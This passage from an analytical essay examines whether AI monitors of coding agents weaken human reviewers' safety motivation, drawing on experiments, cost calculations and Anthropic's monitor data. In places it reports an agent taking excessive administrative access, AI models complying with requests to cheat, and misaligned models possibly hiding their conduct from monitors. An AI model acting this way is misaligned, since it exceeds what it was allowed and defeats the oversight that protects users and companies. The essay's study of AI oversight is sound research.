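It is less clear whether the one-option group shifted the blame to somebody else. They held the AI's developer about as responsible as the other groups did. Faas and colleagues summarise the ratings of the AI's responsibility as unchanged too, but they also report a significant difference in those ratings between people with one option and people with six. If the ratings were stable, people with one option took less of the blame without giving more to anyone else. That could be worse for a company than a shift in blame, because nobody would feel more obliged to prevent the next crash.

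The experiment measured a judgement about one event. Participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" once, minutes after the crash. The researchers had no earlier rating to compare it with and didn't check how participants felt a week later. Someone who pressed the only available button and then denied responsibility for the crash might still care a great deal about drones hitting people.

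### Whether two options are enough

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice. The researchers warn against "pseudo-choices", which look like decisions but give the person no real influence. The conclusion is attractive to a company because it suggests that adding a second button is enough to keep reviewers feeling responsible, but a button that gives reviewers no real influence would be a pseudo-choice.

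The tenth flight in the researchers' own experiment was a pseudo-choice, because no action could have saved the drone. People with six options felt more responsible than people with one, though they had no more power to prevent the crash. They learned from the feedback why the action they picked had failed, but they had no obvious way of knowing that the others would have failed too. The researchers measured responsibility only on this flight, where extra options preserved the feeling of responsibility without giving people the control that would justify it.

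The first nine flights offered a real choice because only one action would save the drone. A person can have real responsibility with just two options, as long as they lead to different outcomes and the person has the time and information to tell them apart. If all the options end in the same crash, the person lacks real responsibility even with six to choose from.

If Ines's screen had the buttons "Approve" and "Approve and notify the team", both would delete the logs. "Approve" and "Reject" would give her a real choice, but only if she can open the directory and take ten minutes to find out what it contains. People may also fail to treat refusal as an option. Participants in the drone experiment could refuse every available action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

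A real choice can also reduce safety, because when the AI is always right, a second option only gives the person a way to be wrong. Human choice adds safety when the AI makes mistakes that the person can notice. That is the usual reason for having a reviewer, but there were no such mistakes in the first nine flights. A company that keeps a second button only so that somebody will feel responsible adds the risk of human error and creates a moral crumple zone.

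### Who seems free to choose

The drone experiment seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Nyilasy and colleagues that people who imagined making a mistake with a teammate took more responsibility for it when the teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague. The two results fit together if people hold someone responsible to the extent that the person seemed free to act differently. In the bank scenarios, the AI seemed bound by its instructions, while the person could use their own judgement. In the drone experiment, the AI had taken away the person's freedom to act differently.

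The bank experiments partly support this explanation. In the experiment where participants judged another employee, differences in how free the team members seemed statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues' measure of responsibility may also have exaggerated the effect, because participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a single scale, and anyone who thought it silly to blame software had to blame the person more. Participants in the drone experiment rated each party separately.

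If this explanation is right, an AI critic that only comments should leave Ines feeling at least as responsible as before, because she still makes the decision. A gate should make her feel less responsible. Felt responsibility could therefore rise under one monitor and fall under another, with no change in how much a company's reviewers care about safety.

### Moral disengagement

Feeling less responsible could still lead people to behave worse, even if their values stay the same. The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement explains how. Bandura argues in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002) that people normally control their behavior by anticipating how they will feel about it. Someone who thinks theft is wrong expects to feel ashamed of stealing, so she doesn't steal. But this self-control works only when something activates it, and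 people have many ways to prevent that.

Bandura describes eight of these. Six could easily occur in code review, though the examples here are invented.

| Mechanism | What a reviewer might think or do |
|---|---|
| Displacing responsibility | "The monitor passed it, so it's the monitor team's problem" |
| Diffusing responsibility | "Four of us looked at this" |
| Ignoring consequences | Never asks what happened to the customers |
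| Using euphemisms | Calls a risky deletion "cleanup" |
| Making flattering comparisons | "Other teams don't even read these" |
| Finding a moral justification | "Delaying the release would hurt customers more" |

The other two, dehumanising victims and blaming them, seem less likely to matter here. Bandura also lists the passive voice as a way to hide who did something. For example, "the deletion was approved" in an incident report leaves out both Ines and the people who run the monitor.

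His examples come mostly from massacres, executions, arms dealing and the tobacco industry, where people did things they knew were harmful. A reviewer who trusts a monitor too much is doing something much milder, and she may not think of it as wrong. The theory applies best when she suspects something is dangerous and uses the monitor as a reason not to find out.

Bandura distinguishes between a sense of duty to one's superiors and a sense of accountability for the effects of one's actions. A reviewer could feel a strong duty to her superiors and clear her queue every day, yet not feel accountable for what happens to customers. This makes it risky to rely on general questions about responsibility. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them agreed they felt responsible for the task, but might have answered differently if asked whether they would feel responsible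 for an injury caused by a faulty board.

In *It's not my responsibility*, Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) used two realistic work simulations to test whether people displace responsibility when they work with a decision-making algorithm. In the first, with 276 participants, people whose algorithm restricted their autonomy were more likely to make unethical choices that benefited the organisation at customers' expense. In the second, with 256 participants, people with the restrictive algorithm felt less personally responsible for the harm their decisions caused. They attributed responsibility to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

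This result goes further than the drone experiment because people behaved worse as well as feeling less responsible. The same could happen at companies whose AI tells reviewers what to do. But the researchers measured behavior while the restriction was in place, so the experiments don't show that the effect carries over to other work. The algorithm also directed the participants' own decisions, whereas an AI monitor mainly restricts the coding agent.

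### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them. In the main task, participants saw the result of each of ten die rolls and reported it for money. A reported 1 paid one cent and a reported 6 paid six cents, so participants could earn more by lying.

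In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Others trained the machine by choosing example data made up of honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

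| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person | About 95% |
| A machine following the person's rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on data the person chose | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal the person set on a dial | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

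Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by how easily people could avoid spelling out what they wanted. A person who writes "report 6" has to face that she is asking for a lie, whereas with the dial she can ask for profit and leave the rest to the machine. Writing false rules is also quite explicit, so this doesn't explain the drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not predicted. Perhaps, for some people, having a machine make the false report put enough distance between them and the lie.

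The results don't fit well with the idea that delegation makes people stop caring about honesty. The groups in the first study were randomly assigned, so they should have started with about the same values. If people no longer minded being dishonest, they would have had little reason to cheat less when they had to write the cheating down. They seem to have kept their standards but found them easier to get around when instructions were vaguer, much as Bandura's theory predicts.

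Later experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. After people had done similar tasks themselves and delegated them to both humans and machines, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had asked a human or machine to cheat. The researchers asked about moral emotions in all four main studies and found no clear pattern. They did not test whether people who had cheated through a machine became less honest in other situations.

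### Wanting a cheat and trusting a guard

We can't conclude from these numbers that people who hand safety to an AI monitor will behave much worse. The people who turned the dial towards profit wanted a false report because it paid them, and the machine helped them get it without asking directly for something they knew was wrong. Ines, by contrast, wants the logs to survive. Nobody gets hurt if the monitor works as she hopes, and she loses something too if it fails, so her mistake would be trusting it too much.

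The comparison works better for the developer who runs the agent. Suppose he tells it to finish a database migration by Friday, whatever it takes. He would benefit if it skipped the slow safety checks, but he never has to ask for that, which makes his instruction close to the dial in the experiments. If there is a monitor, he has a further excuse, because he can tell himself that it would have stopped anything really dangerous. A company could reduce the temptation by making developers state which shortcuts an agent may take, because people in the experiments cheated less when they had to be explicit.

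Replacing human agents with AI also removed some resistance to bad requests. When people asked for full cheating, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied about 60% of the time in a tax-reporting task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. A monitor could supply some of the missing resistance. The most effective safeguard the researchers tested was an explicit ban on misreporting in the specific task, added to the end of the user's instructions.

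### Employee monitoring and the sense of agency

Monitoring the people themselves has a different effect on responsibility. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could easily be because employers monitor people more closely where misconduct is already common.

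The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they would be working under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The monitored employees cheated more and were more likely to say that the authority in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour.

Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. They argue that people who feel watched come to see good behaviour as the watcher's concern and then do things they themselves consider immoral. If so, the monitoring changed their behaviour but not their standards. The experiment did not follow participants after the surveillance ended.

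Monitoring can also make people more honest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a study of telemarketing workers who earned bonuses for collecting pledges and lost money for pledges that turned out to be false. Cheating went up when the company made its checks look less thorough than they were, but a substantial number of workers did not cheat more. The researchers thought that some people behave well out of goodwill towards their employer, and that strict monitoring might erode this goodwill.

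The possible loss of goodwill towards an employer is more relevant to moral buy-in than the cheating is, because goodwill can outlast any one task. Such a loss would be a form of crowding-out. The workers who behave well when nobody is checking may also be the ones who report hazards unasked, so losing their goodwill would harm a company most.

With AI monitors, this risk again arises mainly if the company uses them to track its reviewers as well as the coding agent. Thiel and colleagues found that monitored people cheated less when the experimenter treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward. They recommend giving employees a say in what the company monitors and access to their own data. For reviewers, this could mean agreeing in advance that the company will use approval times to spot overload and not to rank people.

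### How caring could fade over time

Nearly all of these results concern what people felt or did within a single session, but Bandura describes how moral disengagement could cause lasting change. A person first does something mildly wrong and feels uncomfortable. The discomfort lessens with repetition, so worse acts become bearable, and the person may not notice how much they have changed. Bandura's example is a prison guard whose only part in executions was to strap the condemned person's legs to the chair. At first he thought about it when he got home, but by the end of 126 executions, he said, "it was just another job".

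Something similar could happen to Ines in a small way. The first time she approves a request despite her doubts, she might worry about it all evening. Nothing goes wrong, because the monitor was right, and by the fiftieth time she no longer feels the doubt. But unlike the guard, who knew that somebody died every time, Ines has seen 50 requests turn out to be harmless, so some of her lost worry is just experience. It would be more alarming if she learned that an approval had hurt customers and didn't mind.

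The closest evidence of change over time comes from the drone experiment. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports how the same 274 people answered questions about their work after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth flights. After the first flight, people with one option rated the work about as important and meaningful as the others did. By the ninth, the gap between them and the four-option group had widened by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale, and the gap with the six-option group had widened by 0.40. The gap with the two-option group had not widened significantly.

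This decline within 40 minutes is worth taking seriously, since a reviewer might spend years in such a job. It also began before the tenth flight, so the crash the researchers arranged can't explain it. But people whose only task was to press the one available button had good reason to find their work less important. They also enjoyed the task about as much as the other groups did, though enjoyment, the study's measure of motivation, has little to do with safety motivation. The researchers did not restore these people's choices afterwards to see whether the work would feel important again.

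Bandura also distinguishes between refraining from harm and actively doing good. The experiments on cheating and unethical choices measure whether people refrain from harm. Moral buy-in shows more clearly in what people do without being asked, such as writing to the security team about an agent's passwords. None of these experiments tested that. After every decision, the researchers asked the drone participants to comment on the options they hadn't chosen, so their comments can't show what they would have raised unasked.

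## Checking less and the safety of the whole system

Premise 4 is that the safety lost when people do less beside a monitor outweighs the safety the monitor adds. A drop in checking isn't enough to establish this. For instance, the students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked missed more of the defects it hadn't marked, but together with the robot they found more defects than people working alone. To know whether a company ends up safer, we need to know how much its reviewers caught before, how much they catch now, and which faults the monitor can't detect.

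### When a check is worth its cost

The comparison of costs in the volunteer's dilemma assumed that a fault was present. Ines usually can't know that, so she also has to consider p, the chance that a request is faulty. With m for the monitor's catch rate, L for the loss if a fault gets through and c for the cost of checking, a check that would certainly find the fault is worth making when

p(1 − m)L > c.

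The left side is the expected loss if she approves without looking. Suppose one request in 500 would do $50,000 of damage, and finding out what a directory contains takes ten minutes, or about $15 of her time. Without a monitor, the expected loss is $100 a request, so she should check them all. A monitor that catches 80% of faults reduces the loss to $20, so checking is still just worthwhile. One that catches 89% reduces it to $11, so she should stop checking.

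Stopping the checks reduces safety even when it is the right decision. Over 10,000 requests, the better monitor lets through about two faults that Ines would have caught. Those faults cost roughly $110,000, while catching them would have taken $150,000 of her time. The company is richer and slightly less safe than if she had kept checking, but far safer than if it had neither her checks nor the monitor.

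Safety motivation matters in this rule because the company, not Ines, loses the $50,000. Her decision depends on how much she would mind that loss. If she gives it half its real weight, she will stop checking beside the 80% monitor, even though the company would still want her to continue.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, modeled a fuller version of this problem. Their worker can do a task by hand, use an AI and check the result, or use an AI without checking. In their main example, succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. They proved that a small difference in ability can abruptly change the worker's best choice. One person may do the whole task by hand while another with almost the same abilities passes on the AI's output unchecked, although neither is lazy or wrong about how good the AI is. A better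 AI can therefore make some workers less valuable to their employer. Ines's choice isn't quite the same, because she reviews work instead of producing it, but she has the same reason to stop checking earlier than her company would like.

Ines also has to guess m. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats such guesses as part of the problem, because workers who misjudge an AI's ability will also misjudge how much effort to make. The value of m also varies with the kind of fault. A monitor might catch nearly every attempt to send passwords outside the company but almost no breaches of a record-keeping law. If Ines relied on the monitor's average, she could stop checking altogether, when she ought to ignore the first kind of fault and check for the second as if she had no monitor.

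### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

The best-known evidence that a better AI can lead to worse decisions comes from recruitment. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a model much like the rule above. An AI assesses a candidate for a recruiter, who can accept the assessment or put in effort C to study the application and be certain of deciding correctly. If a correct decision is worth 1 and C is 0.1, studying is worthwhile only when the recruiter is less than 90% sure after seeing the AI's assessment.

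This recruiter studies every application if the AI is useless and none if it is perfect, and makes no mistakes in either case. With an AI between the two, the recruiter skips some applications and gets a few of them wrong, so accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves. The result depends on the assumption that effort guarantees the right answer. Dell'Acqua concedes that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that the basic tension would remain without it.

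To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. The recruiters were randomly assigned to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and were told how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications before the 32 that counted, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

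Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, opened more of its sections and followed the AI's advice less often. They also made slightly better decisions. Most of this advantage came from experienced recruiters.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, used the paper's regression results to work out how often each group was right:

| AI assistance | AI alone | Recruiters |
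|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The two AI groups differ by one percentage point, which is not statistically significant. Dell'Acqua found a significant difference on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but Collins notes that the result barely passed the usual threshold. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

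He also points out that the instructions described the two AIs in different words. The stronger one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to the description more than to the AI's accuracy. If so, a company might keep reviewers alert by describing a good monitor more cautiously, without making it less accurate.

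Collins's other objection matters more for premise 4. The stronger AI was right 85% of the time, so recruiters who simply copied it would have beaten every group except the one with the perfect AI. Because they overruled it, the recruiters were more than ten points less accurate than the AI. It is odd to describe this as falling asleep, since they would have done better by relying on the AI more.

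Even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't support premise 4. It suggests that people can do worse with a better AI than with a weaker one, but recruiters with either AI did better on average than recruiters with none. An organisation choosing between two monitors might worry about this result, but one deciding whether to have a monitor at all has less reason to.

Agarwal and colleagues found that fact-checkers made less effort when the AI was confident, but the drop was too small to cancel the benefit of more precise advice. The best design they found let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the rest to people. This was significantly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI, which at the time was GPT-4o. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best design would still send some statements to people but would hardly be more accurate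 than the AI alone. For a simple task, untrained people may soon add so little accuracy that a drop in their effort would hardly matter.

### Why better AI makes vigilance expensive

A company could try paying its reviewers to keep checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their "human-AI contracting paradox", as errors become rarer, reviewers must put effort into reading output that is almost always correct, and the pay needed to make that worthwhile rises sharply.

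Suppose a company can't see whether a reviewer has read an item, so it pays a bonus whenever the final result is correct. Reading takes $1 worth of effort and changes the result only if the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, the bonus has to be at least $10 to make reading worthwhile. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus has to be at least $100, and if it is wrong one time in a thousand, at least $1,000. The company also pays this bonus nearly every time, since nearly every result is correct whether or not the reviewer read the item.

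Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the results, the payment rises without limit as errors become rarer, though cleverer schemes might slow the growth. Random spot checks of ordinary work don't help either, because even unread work will almost always be correct.

Bastani and Cachon think it may be sensible for a company in this position to delay adopting better AI, to do without the human check and accept occasional failures, or even to choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A more attractive option is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know what to check. For Ines, a monitor with a published list of things it doesn't check could be more useful than one that catches slightly more problems on average.

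Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying people to catch them. If one item in 20 contains a planted error and catching it earns $20, reading is worth an average of $1 an item, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. That is also the most the company pays per item on average. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else.

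Both arguments assume that people care only about pay and their own effort. A reviewer with safety motivation will do some of the checking without a bonus. If Ines values catching a real fault at $500 and reading a request takes $1 worth of effort, she will keep reading without a bonus until fewer than one request in 500 contains a fault that the monitor has missed. Her motivation therefore delays the point at which she stops reading, but she will still stop once the monitor is good enough.

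*The Institutional Window* (2026) applies similar reasoning to skill. In its model, people learn by dealing with the AI's failures and forget while they are not engaged in the work. If π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting, people keep their skill only if they stay engaged in at least γ/(φπ + γ) of cases. If that share is half with today's AI, it rises to 91% with an AI that fails a tenth as often. The paper estimates that a radiology department would have to let its radiologists read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from AI. These figures assume that people learn nothing from checking correct output. If they learn something from it, the required share is lower, but it still rises as the AI improves unless they learn as much from correct output as from failures.

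### Adding up the catch rates

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 60%. The paper multiplies their failure rates, 20% and 40%, to get a joint failure rate of 8%, or 92% reliability. This is correct if the person and the AI fail independently and the person works as hard as before. But their failures are often not independent, and according to the erosion argument, the person works less hard when there is a monitor.

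Suppose instead that a reviewer alone catches 60% of faults. The company adds a monitor that catches 80% of the faults it can see and none of the others. The reviewer then puts in less effort and catches only 20% of the faults the monitor misses. If the monitor catches a share M of all faults and the reviewer catches a share r of the rest, together they catch a share M + r(1 − M).

| | 30% of faults invisible to the monitor | 50% invisible |
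|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 60% | 60% |
| Monitor's share (M) | 56% | 40% |
| Added by the reviewer after easing off | 8.8% | 12% |
| Total | 64.8% | 52% |
| Total if the reviewer had not eased off | 82.4% | 76% |

In both cases the reviewer's catch rate falls by two thirds, but the company ends up safer in one and less safe in the other. Its safety is unchanged when 37.5% of faults are invisible. In the first case, the total rises by 4.8 points, but it could have risen by 22.4 if the reviewer hadn't eased off. That is a serious loss, but it doesn't establish premise 4, which needs the total to fall below 60%.

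A monitor that catches more than 60% of all faults can't make this company less safe in this sense, even if the reviewer catches none. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible where reviewers were good to begin with and the monitor is mediocre or has large blind spots.

The total treats all faults as equally harmful, though, which can hide a loss. When 30% of faults are invisible, the reviewer alone misses 28 visible and 12 invisible faults out of every hundred. With the monitor, about 11 visible and 24 invisible ones get through, so fewer faults escape overall but twice as many invisible ones do. If an invisible fault does more than 1.4 times as much damage as a visible one, the monitor leaves the company worse off.

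Such faults might well do more damage, because nobody has thought to look for them. Anthropic describes how its monitor stopped an agent that was asked to set up read-only billing access but chose a role with full administrative control. The monitor could compare the request with the action, which it couldn't have done for the excessive access Ines's agent already had.

### What people would have added in Anthropic's test

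Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands provides real data for the same calculation. The testers and the monitor judged the same commands separately, and Anthropic reports how often each blocked a command that the other allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 |

The monitor missed 116 commands, and testers caught 6 of those, or 5.2%. If either a person or the monitor could have blocked each command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone.

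Multiplying the failure rates would have given a slightly higher combined catch rate, 90.5%, because it assumes that testers are equally good at catching the commands the monitor blocks and those it allows. Testers actually caught 14.6% of the commands it blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. The second figure is based on only six catches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% is lower than 14.6%. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the monitor.

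Premise 4 fails by a wide margin for people like these testers. If they stopped checking altogether once they had a monitor, the catch rate would be 0.6 points lower than if they kept checking, but still more than six times what they achieved alone. Only a reviewer who would have caught more than 89% of the commands unaided could get a worse result with this monitor.

Such reviewers may exist, particularly where they know the system well and see few requests. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, which a monitor should be best at catching. Deleting a directory of old logs looks dangerous only to someone who knows the law on keeping them. If many of a company's worst faults are like that, its monitor's real catch rate could be far below 89%, and so could the catch rate at which a human reviewer is worth protecting.

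A monitor's catch rate can also improve faster than a person's, because one repair reaches every user at once, whereas a company has to train its reviewers one at a time. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the monitor. In a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary mistakes, so 7% isn't the rate to expect in everyday use.

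### Whether the effort disappears or moves

The catch-rate calculation counts the effort a reviewer withdraws as lost, but she may spend it on something more useful. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. A plan is often a better place to find a problem. If the agent had proposed "clean up old payment logs" at the start of the day, Ines could have asked whether the company still needed them, before the deletion became one request among two hundred.

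If people put more effort into reviewing plans, they can prevent some faults from arising, which can make up for catching fewer later. In the example where half of all faults are invisible, 48 in every hundred get through with the monitor, compared with 40 for the reviewer alone. If the time saved on prompts went into plans and prevented one fault in six, the company would be as safe as it was before. That seems possible for people who send back two plans in five, though many of those rejections must have nothing to do with safety.

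Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

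This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by rejecting one, while someone who has turned off approvals has to interrupt it. The same amount of supervision would therefore produce more interruptions among experienced users. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

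Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), which requires following what the agent is doing. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic didn't list danger among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. These users were engaged with their work, which is good evidence against general apathy but doesn't show how much they cared about safety.

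People also do not automatically pay the most attention where the stakes are highest. When Anthropic's customers built their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as finding unknown security flaws. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

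Only 0.8% of the actions in the customers' data appeared to be irreversible, so people could use the time a monitor saves to read those actions themselves. In the checking rule, L is far larger for an action that nobody can undo, so reading these few could be worthwhile even with an excellent monitor. A company would have to identify them reliably, and Anthropic's figure comes from Claude's own classifications, but a person might do well at reading eight actions in a thousand.

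These figures describe people getting used to an agent, not a monitor, and most users who ran Claude Code without approvals in early 2026 had probably just turned the prompts off. To find out whether monitors shift effort to other work, a company would have to record what reviewers do with the time they save. If they spend it checking plans and irreversible actions, their lower attention to prompts is a good sign. If they use it to release more changes, the company is trading its added safety for speed, as drivers with better brakes do.

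### Results from systems in use

Real outcomes include everything the calculations leave out, such as shifts in effort and riskier work, so when we have them, they are the best test of premise 4. Among flagged Claude Code sessions, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode than with manual approval (2.4% against 6.3%). An AI model graded each session for severity and for how clearly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

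The comparison depends on how often sessions in each mode were flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If auto mode sessions were 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, harm would be equally common in both modes. Because users also chose their own mode, the figures make premise 4 less likely for ordinary developers but can't rule it out.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which provided a baseline. In the other, an AI scored the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, and a single radiologist read most of the low-risk ones. Interim results had shown that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

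Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between one screening and the next, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The interval cancer result matters more, because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, whereas interval cancers are usually ones that screening missed or that grew quickly. The safest conclusion is that the programme did at least as well, and probably somewhat better, with far less human reading.

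This is strong evidence that less human checking doesn't have to make a system less safe. But the trial's designers decided which readings to give up, using an AI they had reason to trust on that task, and no readings were skipped because someone was tired or had lost interest. The trial also couldn't show what happens to radiologists' skill over a career, which is the concern of *The Institutional Window*. Mammograms are also a narrow, familiar kind of case, and later diagnoses reveal what everyone missed, whereas a company that runs coding agents may never learn which faults got through.

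A developer may not know how good its monitor is, either. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

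METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions didn't change. The review covers monitoring possibly misaligned models, which is harder than stopping an obviously dangerous command because such a model might try to hide what it is doing. In the catch-rate calculation, hidden conduct would add to the faults a monitor can't see, and losing a good human reviewer does the most harm when there are many such faults.

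METR's doubts also affect the decision about when to stop checking. Ines could reasonably stop reading requests beside a monitor that catches 89% of faults, because the expected loss from an unread request is $11 and checking it costs $15. If the monitor actually catches only 70% of the faults in her company's work, the expected loss is $30, and she has stopped too soon even though she cares as much as ever.

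## How to measure a loss of safety motivation

If Ines starts checking fewer of the agent's requests, the approval log will show the drop but not the reason. To find the reason, her employer has to look at what else has changed, because each explanation predicts different changes.

| Explanation | Where the change should appear | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Misses increase with time on task, with or without a monitor | A break |
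| Diffusion of responsibility | She checks less when she believes there is another checker | Learning that nobody else is checking |
| Over-reliance | Her mistakes follow the verdict on the screen | Hiding the verdict |
| Risk compensation | The work that people submit becomes riskier | Taking the protection away |
| Lost safety motivation | She also does less in tasks the monitor doesn't cover | Nothing quick, since the loss persists after the monitor is gone |

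A company needs both tests in the last row because exhaustion and lost skill can each look like lost motivation on one of them. An exhausted reviewer may stop writing to the security team about passwords, but she should start again after a holiday. A reviewer who has lost her skill at reading code will do badly even without the monitor, but she can still report something odd when she notices it. Lost motivation is the most likely explanation only if the reviewer neglects hazards the monitor never covered and still neglects them weeks after it is removed. This also assumes she knows what the monitor covers. If she wrongly believes it looks for excessive access, her silence about the passwords may be ordinary diffusion of responsibility.

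### The "Looks Fine to Me" experiment

Outside observers can't easily tell whether somebody is checking well. In the main study of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Before handing in the agent's code, they had to get it past automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

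Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects that had usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they succeeded. An employer who asks reviewers how sure they are will therefore learn very little about whether they succeeded.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, though the extra step was often generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they looked into a risk that mattered for the task, and in 35 they produced a result that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't understand what the result meant. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, so a manager who saw only the misses could easily mistake inexperience for a lack of motivation.

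Time on task tracked success better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on defects they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defects, so it was partly a result of success as well as a cause. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured diligence by keystrokes might therefore rate the more successful work as less diligent.

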